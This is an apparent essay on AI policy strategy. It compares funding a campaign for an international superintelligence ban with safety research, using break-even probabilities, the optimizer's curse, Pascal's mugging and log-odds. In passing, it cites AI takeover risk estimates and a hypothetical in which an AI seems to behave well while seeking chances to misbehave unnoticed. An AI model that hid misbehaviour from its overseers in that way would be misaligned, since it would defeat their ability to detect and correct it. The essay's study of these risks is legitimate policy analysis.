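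Five months is too short to conclude that warnings do not work. Suppose that, if warnings work, there is a 10 percent chance of a law within five months. Seeing no law in that time is then 90 percent likely if warnings work and close to certain if they don't, a ratio of 0.9. Someone who started at 50 percent should lower their estimate that warnings work only to 47 percent. By the end of 2027, the chance of a law if warnings work might be 60 percent. If there is still no law by then, the ratio will be 0.4 and the estimate should fall to 29 percent.

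The incidents were also mild compared with the disasters campaigners have in mind, and some had ordinary explanations. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's models reached the internet because the company and its testing partner misunderstood each other. The obvious remedy is better testing rather than a ban. A larger accident might have a greater effect, but it too could lead to narrow rules if its cause looked easy to fix.

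The incidents were also not responsible for the whole response. ControlAI had been recruiting British parliamentarians for more than a year, and in June Trump had already set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government. The biggest change after the summer was how seriously governments spoke of losing control. The British government turned down a ban in September, but in November Prime Minister Burnham was calling for urgent international agreement. Trump did not join that call. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

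## Comparing a long shot with other uses of the same effort

Money and working years used on a campaign for a ban can't be used for anything else. A campaign that adds half a percentage point to the chance of survival is a poor choice if the same budget would add two points elsewhere, but a good one if it would add only a tenth of a point. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, asks when trying to slow AI down is worthwhile. For him, the question is "the expected value of marginal effort, not the overall probability of success". Marginal effort means the next million dollars or the next person added to what others are already doing.

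### The break-even probability

A funder has a fixed budget, and the best alternative to a ban campaign would raise the chance of survival by A percentage points. The campaign has a probability p of bringing about a ban that would not have come otherwise, and such a ban would raise the chance of survival by G points. There is also a probability b that the campaign backfires and lowers the chance of survival by H points. The campaign's expected gain is then

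p × G − b × H

This equals the alternative's gain when

p = (A + b × H) / G

That value of p is the break-even probability. If the alternative adds 1 point, the campaign has a 10 percent chance of doing 5 points of harm, and a ban would add 60 points, the break-even probability is (1 + 0.1 × 5) / 60, or 2.5 percent.

In the earlier step-by-step example, a campaign raised the chance of a ban from 2.4 to 4.3 percent. That total is above the break-even probability, but the 1.9 points the campaign added are below it, so the funder should choose the alternative. Even if there were no useful alternative, the campaign would have to add more than 0.5 / 60, or about 0.8 points, to outweigh the danger of backfire and be better than doing nothing.

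### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even if the input is half as large | Break-even if it is one and a half times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the alternative (A) | 1 point | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Chance of backfire (b) | 10% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Harm from backfire (H) | 5 points | 2.1% | 2.9% |
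| Gain from a ban (G) | 60 points | 5.0% | 1.7% |

The gain from a ban, G, has the largest effect and is also hard to estimate. Greenblatt originally estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, the international agreement, and 45 percent under Plan D, which relies on small teams inside companies. Greenblatt has since raised the Plan A estimate to about 19 percent, which reduces the difference between the two plans from 38 to 26 points. Using the new difference as G would raise the break-even probability from 3.9 to 5.8 percent.

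Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous should lower every gain and harm in the calculation, not only the gain from a ban, because research cannot remove much danger if there is little to remove. If each gain and harm is a twentieth of its starting value, a ban gains 3 points and the break-even probability is (0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25) / 3, which is still 2.5 percent. Lowering only the gain from a ban to 3 points would raise the break-even probability to 50 percent.

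P(doom) helps to settle whether a ban or research deserves money that could go to problems other than AI, but it does not alone settle the choice between the two. That choice depends on how much of the danger each would remove and how much each would cost.

### Three uses of $50 million

The options below each cost $50 million, and all the other figures are invented.

| Hypothetical option | Added chance of success | Gain if it succeeds | Chance and size of backfire | Expected gain | Gain per $1 million |
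|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for an international ban | 3% | 60 points | 10% × 5 points | 1.3 points | 0.026 points |
| Campaign for domestic regulation | 15% | 5 points | 5% × 2 points | 0.65 points | 0.013 points |
| Technical safety research | 10% | 12 points | 5% × 4 points | 1.0 point | 0.020 points |

Regulation could backfire by slowing careful developers while careless ones abroad continue, and research could do so by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner.

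The ban campaign ranks first here, but it would fall behind research if it added 2 percentage points to the chance of a ban instead of 3. Few forecasters can tell a 2-point increase from a 3-point one. A comparison like this can rule out an option that is ten times worse than another, but it cannot rank options whose expected gains are within a factor of two.

### Diminishing returns

ControlAI estimates a 10 percent chance of a ban with $50 million a year, or 0.2 percentage points per million dollars. Going from $50 million to $500 million would add another 20 points, or 0.044 points per million, less than a quarter of the first rate. The first rate is also somewhat too high, because it is calculated as if a ban had no chance without ControlAI. If the chance were 2 percent anyway, the first $50 million would add 0.16 points per million.

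ControlAI's plans help explain the drop. It expects thirty times as much advertising money to buy only ten to fifteen times as many views, and in its worst case only four times as many. It would also expand its advertising team from about 6 people to about 20, and roughly double that team's salaries to compete with private companies for staff.

If a ban adds 60 points to the chance of survival, ControlAI's figures imply a gain of 0.12 points per million dollars up to $50 million a year, and 0.027 points per million after that. Both gains are higher than the 0.020 points for research in the table, before accounting for backfire. If ControlAI's figures are four times too high, the gains fall to 0.030 and 0.007 points, so the first $50 million a year should go to the campaign and the rest to research. The same split is best if the figures are between about 1.3 and 6 times too high. If they are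 more than six times too high, research is the better use for all of the money.

The missing time limit could cause one such error. If ControlAI needs five years at $50 million a year to reach a 10 percent chance, the first rate drops to a fifth of its value, or 0.024 points per million dollars, which is barely above the rate for research.

Returns can also rise before they fall. ControlAI believes that people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it, so a very small advertising campaign might achieve almost nothing. A donor with $1 million needs to know how much others are giving, because the money could be wasted on a campaign that never gets large enough or could help one that is already working.

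A funder with more money than one option can use well should split it so that the next million would add about the same amount whichever option received it. Suppose a funder has $100 million and thinks that ControlAI's figures are four times too high and that research adds 0.020 points per million however much is spent. Spending everything on the campaign adds about 1.8 points, spending everything on research adds 2, and giving $50 million to each adds 2.5.

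### What a failed campaign leaves behind

So far, a campaign that fails to win a ban has counted as worthless unless it backfires. It may in fact leave weaker rules, tools for checking compliance or a better-informed public. If q is the chance that it leaves something useful without winning a ban, and S is the number of points this adds to the chance of survival, the break-even probability becomes

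p = (A + b × H − q × S) / G

With a 20 percent chance of leaving something worth 3 points, the break-even probability in the original example falls from 2.5 to 1.5 percent.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of MIRI, proposes a measure that could have this kind of value. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development on demand. Governments could build it without agreeing that a halt is necessary, and could use the same monitoring against terrorism and other security threats. Carlsmith makes a similar case for "building the brakes", and thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference.

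As with the ban itself, only results that the campaign caused should count. A weak rule can also do harm by persuading politicians that they have dealt with the problem, and that risk should be counted as part of the risk of backfire.

If the chance of leaving something useful were 30 percent and its value 5 points, the break-even probability would be zero, so the campaign would be worth its budget even if a ban were impossible. But a campaign that asked directly for the weaker rules might then get them for less money, so the ban campaign would have to be compared with that one.

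Research can have side benefits too. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, gives an example in an older essay, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. Researchers might show that a system that seemed to have learned to behave well was looking for chances to misbehave unnoticed. One convincing demonstration could greatly strengthen the case for safety standards, even if the researchers didn't know how to fix the system.

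### How a campaign can backfire

Carlsmith supports serious effort to restrain AI development but thinks it could do more harm than good in several ways. He worries most about concentrated power. Within a country, a regulator can stop a product without owning it, as aviation authorities do with aircraft, but rival countries have no neutral authority that both would trust. If an American company had to explain its methods to international inspectors, the US government would expect China to have them soon afterwards. Governments might then merge their AI projects into one, or the strongest country might impose the rules by force. Either would put enormous power in few hands. Making sure that nobody was secretly improving AI algorithms would also require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

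He also fears that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, and that a clumsy attempt at restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He points out that unrestrained development can concentrate power too. A treaty could limit the danger by expiring unless states renew it or by dividing oversight among several bodies.

Concentrated power would result from a successful ban, so it reduces G. If one successful ban in five led to a lasting tyranny, with a loss of 30 points, G would fall from 60 to 54 and the break-even probability would rise from 2.5 to 2.8 percent. A backlash can happen when a ban fails, and a long shot nearly always fails. If a campaign has a 2.5 percent chance of success, a loss of 20 points in every success lowers the average outcome by 0.5 points, while a loss of just 1 point in every failure lowers it by almost twice as much. Campaigners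 for a long shot therefore have more reason to worry about small harms from a losing campaign than about large flaws in the treaty they want.

Some critics think that warning powerful people about superintelligence makes them want it, and cite the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. One critic wants a mass movement strong enough to overrule politicians. A defender of ControlAI answered that entrepreneurs start companies and researchers do research regardless of what anyone tells them, while democratic governments spread decisions across many people and respond to public opinion.

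OpenAI's founding is weak evidence about how a parliament would react, but the critics are right that b is not zero. It should count only the harm that one more warning would add. The US and Chinese governments have already agreed to hold talks on AI, so another briefing is less likely to alert them to its power than it would have been ten years ago. A briefing could still change the plans of a government that has given AI little attention so far.

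### A pause and the research done during it

The expected gains in the table of options cannot simply be added up, because a pause is worth more if researchers use the time well. The chances of survival in this table are invented.

| | No extra research | Extra research |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 40% | 44% |
| Pause | 46% | 60% |

A pause adds 6 points without the extra research and 16 with it. The extra research adds 4 points without a pause and 14 with one. Someone who measured each alone and added the results would expect doing both to add 10 points, but it adds 20.

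As long as a pause is unlikely, its value depends on safety research far more than the value of the research depends on a pause. If there is a 10 percent chance of a pause, the extra research adds 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14, or 5 points, only 1 more than if a pause were impossible. But the extra research makes a campaign for a pause almost three times as valuable, so people who campaign for one have a strong reason to want safety research funded.

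How much research a pause allows depends on how long it can last. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold a pause for at least a few years but doubts it could last for decades.

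Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time gained by a treaty to make human researchers more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment later. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human biology. He prefers to have AI systems do alignment research under human supervision, which a treaty would have to allow.

Waiting is also risky. A pandemic or nuclear war could destroy civilisation during a pause, and safe superintelligence might have prevented it. Carlsmith puts the annual risk of such a catastrophe at about 0.1 percent, and an average person's annual risk of dying at about 0.75 percent. He concludes that another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. If people will eventually build superintelligence, the case for waiting depends on how fast the risk falls, so even a 99 percent risk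 gives no reason to wait if research cannot lower it.

### Tracing the disagreements to the formula

Barnett and Scher compare four courses the world might take: an Off Switch followed by a halt, a US government project to dominate AI, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They rate each course low, middle or high for four dangers. Only the halt gets a low rating for the risk of losing control of AI. It also gets low ratings for misuse and war, and a middle rating for locking in a bad regime. In their view, the other three all carry "an unacceptable risk of catastrophic harm".

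These ratings describe how dangerous each course would be if the world took it. They support a high value for G, but they do not measure how much a million dollars could do to bring about a halt, which Barnett and Scher concede would be difficult. Anyone who concludes that all the money should go to a halt must also believe that the money would achieve very little elsewhere, so that A is close to zero. Carlsmith accepts that reasoning for people who are highly confident that humanity can survive only through a ban lasting several decades. He thinks nobody should be that confident, so he opposes giving up technical research.

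Karnofsky expects A to be much larger. He thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the effort to prevent one barely grows, and that many modest measures could improve that chance. He favours alignment research, safety standards, better protection against theft of AI models, and AI companies that are more careful than their rivals. Each would help a little if it partly succeeded, even if the others failed. For example, a voluntary standard with lenient auditors might still make companies more cautious. To illustrate how such gains add up with invented numbers, a 50 percent chance of 1 point, a 15 percent chance of 4 and a 2 percent chance of 15 have an expected value of 1.4 points, slightly more than the ban campaign in the table of options. Karnofsky also thinks most people can reasonably choose between these measures by what suits them. A is different for an engineer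 who would be an excellent researcher but a poor lobbyist than for a former diplomat.

Supporters of a controlled build-up, such as the one the AI Futures Project proposes, want an international agreement but not a complete halt. They hope that AI systems stronger than today's, but still under human control, can do much of the alignment research, and they think a broad ban on AI research would slow that work. Some of them have run war games in which such agreements often broke down, so they don't want to rely on having thirty years. Supporters of a halt answer that an AI capable of the hardest alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust.

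Forethought doubts that the threat meant to enforce the controlled build-up would work. Under that threat, both countries would lose their data centres if either broke the agreement. But if the United States broke it, China would have to accept enormous damage to its own economy to carry out the threat. It also couldn't be sure of stopping the Americans, who might already have copied their best models elsewhere. China might therefore prefer to join the race.

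If a halt would add 60 percentage points to the chance of survival and a controlled build-up would add 35, campaigning for a halt is better only if it raises the halt's chance of success at least 58 percent as much as the same effort would raise the build-up's. Some supporters of a halt see it as a controlled build-up plus two or three further steps, which would put that ratio above 58 percent. Their opponents think governments would find a halt much harder to accept, though one concedes that it might appeal more to people who dislike technology in general. Both plans begin with monitoring chips and bringing the United States and China into an agreement, so for now the same work could serve either.

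The table changes one input of the original example for each view. The values are invented and are not estimates by the people named.

| View | Input changed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | 2.5% |
| Other courses achieve almost nothing (close to Barnett and Scher) | A falls from 1 to 0.1 points | 1.0% |
| Many modest measures work (Karnofsky) | A rises to 2 points | 4.2% |
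| Warnings speed up the race (ControlAI's critics) | b rises from 10 to 30 percent | 4.2% |
| A ban could concentrate power (Carlsmith's main worry) | G falls from 60 to 45 points | 3.3% |
| Without a halt, a controlled build-up would probably keep people safe | G falls to 25 points | 6.0% |

If everyone agreed that a campaign would add 3 percentage points to the chance of a ban, only the original example and the view close to Barnett and Scher's would justify funding it.

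### The optimizer's curse

Funders who pick the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three projects are all worth zero, and each estimate is correct on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because choosing the highest tends to select a project whose value was overestimated. With ten such projects, it would average about 1.5. The disappointment is smaller when the projects' true values differ a lot, a result that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007.

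Estimates for long shots are especially prone to this, because their errors are large and few people can check them. The people who start a campaign also tend to be the ones who most expect it to work, so a donor may see mainly optimistic estimates before comparing any options.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It moves each estimate towards what is normal for options of its kind:

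corrected estimate = base rate + w × (claim − base rate)

The weight w is τ² / (τ² + s²), where τ is the spread of true values among comparable options and s is the typical error of the claim. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving the instructions given to language models, applies the same correction to test results. The correction barely changes a precise measurement but moves a very noisy one almost to the average.

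The next table shows the correction to a claim that a campaign has a 10 percent chance of success, assuming a base rate of 2 percent and a spread of 2 percentage points among comparable campaigns.

| Typical error of the claim | Weight on the claim | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.80 | 8.4% |
| 2 points | 0.50 | 6.0% |
| 4 points | 0.20 | 3.6% |
| 8 points | 0.06 | 2.5% |

It seems reasonable to assume an error of 4 points or more for a claim based mostly on gut feeling. The corrected chance of 3.6 percent is still the total chance of a ban. If a ban had a 1 percent chance without the campaign, the campaign would add 2.6 points, just above the original break-even probability of 2.5 percent.

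The result depends on the base rate, which is very uncertain when estimated from past treaties. With a base rate of 6 percent and the same weight of 0.20, the corrected chance would be 6.8 percent. The method is also rough for small probabilities because it assumes that errors above and below the true value are equally likely, although no chance can be lower than zero. Applying the same weight to the logarithm of the odds avoids this problem. With the original base rate, it gives 2.8 percent instead of 3.6.

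Correcting estimates for unreliability can change which option comes first. *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, an online discussion, warns that the option with the highest estimate can be the wrong choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In the table of options, the ban campaign has an expected gain of 1.3 points and research has 1.0. If similar projects typically add 0.3 points, and the ban estimate gets a weight of 0.2 and the research estimate 0.6, the corrected gains are 0.5 points for the ban campaign and 0.72 for research, which puts research first. But estimates for alignment research are also very uncertain, and if both estimates get the same weight, the ban campaign stays ahead.

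*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between options after testing them, finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. A funder who wants to avoid a bad choice may need a different method from one who wants to predict how much the chosen project will achieve.

If a forecaster started from the record of past treaties, the estimate already includes the base rate, and shrinking it towards that rate again would make it too low. A ControlAI author lowered an initial guess after thinking through the barriers to a ban, so the 10 percent figure may already include some scepticism about a ban's chances.

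## Decision rules for small chances of success

The comparisons so far ranked options by expected gain. A campaign with a 2 percent chance of raising the probability of survival from 20 to 80 percent adds an expected 1.2 percentage points, the same as research that is certain to raise it from 20 to 21.2 percent. Humanity has a 21.2 percent chance of survival either way, so someone who cares only about survival has no reason to prefer one to the other. Many people would still choose the research because it feels safer.

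The choice is harder when the alternative does a different kind of good. A donor who could save one life for certain through a health charity might prefer that to a tiny chance of saving everyone. Donors may also want to be sure that their own money achieved something. Philosophers disagree about whether either attitude is reasonable.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks there is only a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word. But Pascal maximises expected value and counts every extra day of happy life equally, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 days, and Pascal values his wallet at one day, so by his own rule he has to hand it over. According to the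 EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the idea came from Yudkowsky, whose mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

Philosophers call Pascal's rule fanatical. Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good enough outcome, however small, is better than a certain but modest good. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives an example in which a donor can either save one life for certain or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives.

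A campaign for a ban differs from a Pascal's mugging in two ways, although a critic could equate them because both ask for money in return for a small chance of an enormous benefit. The mugger finds out how likely Pascal thinks the prize is, then names one large enough to make up for the low probability. A campaigner can't increase the prize in this way, because survival is worth the same whatever chance the listener gives the ban. The listener can also check the campaigner's claims against the record of past treaties.

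*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) makes the problem harder to dismiss. Its mugger asks for a pint in a pub, relying on the tiny chance that an everyday act will change humanity's long-term future. One possible answer is that buying the pint is about as likely to harm the future as to help it. To make a better case than the mugger's, a campaigner needs reasons to expect a policy to do more good than harm.

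### Ignoring very small probabilities

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. One reason is the St Petersburg game. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds £1 to the expected value, and the number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximised expected winnings would pay £1 million to play, although the chance of getting the money back is about 1 in 524,000.

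Proposals to ignore very small chances go back to the eighteenth century, and *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* names D'Alembert and Buffon among those who made them. Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, while Monton sets it at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. A policy's chance of success is 100 times Buffon's threshold and 20 trillion times Monton's if it is 1 percent, and still ten times Buffon's if it is 0.1 percent.

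A threshold could still matter to an extreme pessimist. Under Buffon's rule, someone who puts humanity's chance of survival at 0.005 percent, whatever anyone does, would have to treat survival as impossible and stop working for it.

Simple thresholds give different answers depending on how finely a forecaster describes the outcomes. A ban with a 1 percent chance could be divided into 1,000 versions, each with its own date and list of members and a chance of 1 in 100,000. Every version falls below Buffon's threshold, although the ban as a whole is far above it. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, discusses a tidier rule. One way is to rank all outcomes from worst to best and leave out only the two ends, for example the worst and best 0.01 percent. The answer then doesn't depend on how many versions of the ban the forecaster lists.

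Wilkinson defends fanaticism by showing what people must accept if they reject it. His main argument uses a chain of trades, such as one that starts with saving one life for certain. Each trade reduces the chance of success by a hundredth of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by ten, so the first trade gives a 99 percent chance of saving ten. Most people would accept any one of these trades. After 1,375 of them, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Someone who prefers the certain life to this last gamble must refuse at least one trade or believe that a series of improvements can end in something worse.

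Beckstead and Thomas call people who accept every trade in the chain reckless and people who refuse one timid. Timid people have to turn down an improvement that has almost no downside. Their choices can also depend on events they cannot affect. Suppose a donor puts a ceiling on how good the world can be, so that each extra happy life counts for less when there have already been many. The donor's best choice today would then depend on how many happy people lived thousands of years ago or live on other planets.

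Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) replies that the more plausible moderate views avoid some of these problems, and that fanatics face the others too. Tarsney (*Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, 2026) argues that a rational person may take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but rules out the most sweeping forms of both fanaticism and its opposite. A funder deciding whether to pay for a whole campaign with a 1 percent chance of success doesn't have to settle this dispute, because doctors and insurers routinely deal with probabilities smaller than that.

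### One donor's share of a campaign

A campaign may depend on thousands of people, each with a much smaller chance of affecting the result than the campaign as a whole. If a $50 million campaign would raise the chance of a ban by 1 percentage point, and every dollar helps equally, then a $5,000 donation, a ten-thousandth of the budget, would raise it by one in a million.

Suppose a $5,000 donation to a campaign for an AI ban raises the chance of a ban by one in a million, and a ban would raise the chance of human survival by 60 percentage points. The donation then raises the chance of survival by 0.00006 points, which saves an expected 4,800 of the 8 billion people alive. A donor who maximises expected value would therefore choose the campaign over a health charity that could save one life with the same money, while a donor who treats one in a million as zero would choose the charity.

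The next table applies Buffon's threshold to different amounts of money for the same cause.

| Who decides | Money | Added chance of a ban | Under a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor | $5,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Ignore |
| A club of 100 donors | $500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Borderline |
| The campaign | $50 million | 1 in 100 | Count |
| A movement of five such campaigns, if their effects add up | $250 million | 1 in 20 | Count |

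If each of the 10,000 donors applies the threshold to their own donation, none gives and the campaign never happens. A foundation that applied the same threshold to a single $50 million grant would fund the campaign. The money would have the same effect in both cases, so it is hard to see why the number of donors should matter.

The best reason for applying a threshold to each person is that a donor controls only one donation. If nobody else gives, $5,000 may buy nothing. That possibility justifies lowering the estimate of what the money adds, perhaps from one in a million to one in ten million, but it doesn't justify treating the estimate as zero. Applying the threshold to the whole movement is too lenient, because almost any useless project can claim to belong to a movement with a fair chance of success. The donor still has to estimate how much the particular project adds.

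Voting raises the same problem. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate's victory would be worth $100 to each of 50 million people. The vote's expected benefit is $500, which seems worth an hour's effort. Few people would call a voter a victim of Pascal's mugging, and the EA Forum entry argues that the case for trying to prevent a catastrophe is not fundamentally different.

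In both cases the small number is a change in a probability that may itself be large. A vote might raise a candidate's chance from 48 to 48.00001 percent, and a donation might raise humanity's chance of survival from 40 to 40.00006 percent. Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero has no effect on either choice, because neither 48 nor 40 percent is tiny. To dismiss the donation, the donor needs a stronger rule that also ignores tiny changes in probability.

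That stronger rule can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose there are a million equally likely futures, and a person ignores any one-in-a-million change in probability. Each trade pays £1 in every future but costs £1,000,001 in one of them. The person accepts every trade because the chance of the loss is one in a million. After a million trades, with the loss in a different future each time, the person has gained £1 million and lost £1,000,001 in every future, and so is £1 poorer whichever future occurs.

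### Wanting to make a difference

Some donors accept all this and still prefer the health charity because they want to be confident that they personally made a difference. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explained that this wish steers people away from preventing extinction because humanity will either die out early or it won't, and the chance that one person's contribution changes the outcome is minuscule. A donor who mainly wants to be confident of making a difference should therefore choose another cause.

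Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this preference differs from ordinary caution, although people often describe it that way. Someone who is cautious about how the world turns out worries most about the worst outcomes, including extinction. Only caution about one's own effect favours the small, safe gain. They illustrate the difference with Jon, who can help after a landslide. If the disaster is severe, he can save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he can save two and one will die. Jon hopes for the severe disaster because he would save more people, but a kind person would not hope for that.

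This attitude can lead a group to a worse result. Imagine 100 donors, each of whom can either save one life for certain or fund one of 100 possible treatments for a disease. Exactly one treatment works and would save 200 lives, but nobody knows which one it is. A donor who funds a treatment has a 99 percent chance of achieving nothing, so donors who want to be sure of making a difference all choose the certain life, and together they save 100 people. If each had funded a different treatment, they would have saved 200. If 1,000 people were equally at risk, the donors' caution would have cut each person's chance of rescue from 20 to 10 percent.

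Even a single donor can end up choosing a worse set of prospects. Suppose that without the donor's help, 100 people will survive if a coin lands heads and nobody will if it lands tails.

| Option | Survivors if heads | Survivors if tails | Difference the donor makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | None |
| Safe project | 110 | 10 | 10 more survivors either way |
| Risky project | 12 | 112 | 88 fewer or 112 more |

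The safe project gives an even chance of 10 or 110 survivors, and the risky one gives an even chance of 12 or 112. The risky project is therefore better for the people in danger. But a donor who wants to be sure of making a positive difference will choose the safe one. Philosophers say that this choice violates stochastic dominance, the principle that better outcomes are preferable when the probabilities are the same.

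*Better difference-making views* suggests ways to repair the preference. One is to sort each option's results from worst to best before comparing them, so the donor compares 12 with 10 and 112 with 110. This removes the problem in the table, but the donor gives up part of the original wish to know that the donation made things better.

Greaves and colleagues claim only that wanting to make a difference can conflict with wanting the world to go well. They do not claim that it is always wrong, and it may help to give a person's life meaning. But a campaigner who would be upset to see a rival group win the ban should consider which of the two desires is their real motive.

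### Many long shots or one bold bet

Karnofsky uses the term "hits-based giving" for funding projects that will mostly fail, in the hope that a few will succeed on a huge scale. A foundation that makes 100 independent grants, each with a 2 percent chance of success, has an 87 percent chance of at least one success. If its staff approved only grants they expected to make a visible difference, they would reject all 100.

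The approach works less well if all the grants depend on the same event. Twenty campaigns for a ban on superintelligence could all fail because of one election. A funder gets more protection by combining a ban campaign with research and better chip monitoring, though these may also be worth less if superintelligence arrives early.

Spreading money thinly can also be a mistake when the goal is distant and the odds are unfavourable. Suppose a gambler has $250, needs $1,000 by morning, and can bet on red at an American roulette wheel, where each bet has a 47.4 percent chance of doubling the stake. The next table compares this with a game in which each bet has a 55 percent chance.

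| How the gambler bets | Chance of reaching $1,000 at roulette | Chance in the favourable game |
|---|---|---|
| $250, then $500 if the first bet wins | 22% | 30% |
| $50 at a time | 10% | 65% |
| $10 at a time | 0.03% | 99% |

Mathematicians call the first strategy bold play. At roulette, a gambler who makes small bets plays more spins, and the casino's advantage adds up over them. When the odds favour the gambler, small bets work better.

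The case for bold play in AI policy depends on what people expect modest measures to achieve. If these measures only delay disaster, as many supporters of a halt believe, one large campaign may be the best chance. Karnofsky expects them to add up, which would make patient work better. The comparison with gambling is limited because a gambler knows the odds and loses only money. A large political campaign that fails can damage other routes to survival, and a funder who wrongly thinks the situation is desperate may take that risk needlessly.

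### Measuring progress in log-odds

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay on "death with dignity", in which he wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment. He thought its chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would hardly motivate anyone. He suggested that people aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the log-odds of survival. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, landfish (2022) reports hearing Yudkowsky say nearly all of this on other days, although the essay's date and title made it look like a joke.

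If p is the chance of survival, the log-odds in bits are the logarithm to base 2 of the odds:

log-odds = log₂ [p / (1 − p)]

Each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 90% to 92% | 2 | 0.35 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.01 |

This measure lets a pessimist see progress that looks negligible in percentage points. It can also help people with very different survival estimates agree on how useful something is. Suppose researchers solve a major problem in alignment. An optimist's estimate of survival might rise from 80 to 90 percent, and a pessimist's from 1 to 2 percent. The optimist's gain is ten times the pessimist's in percentage points, but the two gains are nearly equal in bits, at 1.2 and 1.0.

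A commenter on the essay compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark. Finding the first digit provides 3.3 bits of information because it rules out nine of ten possibilities. Two thieves can agree on that even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten.

If a person has one overall survival estimate, options rank in the same order by log-odds as by probability, because whatever raises one raises the other. The order can change if they instead calculate the gain in bits under each hypothesis and average the results. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be very hard, with a 1 percent chance of survival, or fairly easy, with a 90 percent chance.

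| Option | Survival if alignment is hard | Survival if alignment is easy | Average gain in points | Average gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 1% | 90% | None | None |
| Project for the hard case | 2% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Project for the easy case | 1% | 92% | 1.0 | 0.18 |

The overall chance of survival starts at 45.5 percent. The project for the hard case raises it to 46 percent, and the project for the easy case raises it to 46.5 percent. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should therefore choose the project for the easy case, even though the average gain in bits is almost three times as high for the hard-case project. The two measures favor different projects whenever the chance that alignment is hard is between about 26 and 67 percent. Many people's estimates fall in that range, so they should average the probabilities before converting to bits.

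Averaging log-odds can also make information look harmful. If humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 percent, the overall chance is 0.55 percent. But if someone is about to find out which is true, averaging the log-odds of the two possible findings gives a chance of only 0.32 percent. A person trying to keep that average high would rather not know, even though the knowledge could improve their plans.

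A defender of the measure answered that it is a guide for the short term. Someone who expects many more chances to bet doesn't stake everything on a 51 percent chance of doubling their money, because losing would rule out all later bets. While the chance of success is low, pursuing small gains in log-odds similarly preserves later opportunities. This is sound advice for someone who expects more opportunities, but it is the opposite of bold play, which suits a gambler who expects no better ones. Both ultimately need to maximise the probability of reaching their goal.

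### Playing to one's outs

landfish agrees with much of Yudkowsky's strategy but finds "dying with dignity" demotivating, and prefers a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly looks for "outs", the cards that could still win the game. Suppose the player will lose next turn without one of two particular cards, and 40 cards remain in the deck. The chance of drawing one is 5 percent. The player should still use this turn to prepare for it, even if that makes the likely defeat heavier, because a narrow defeat is worth no more than a heavy one.

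For someone who thinks a ban can come only after a serious accident, playing to one's outs would mean drafting the treaty and finding sponsors now. The work will probably go unused, and a person can do it while still believing the chance of success is 5 percent.

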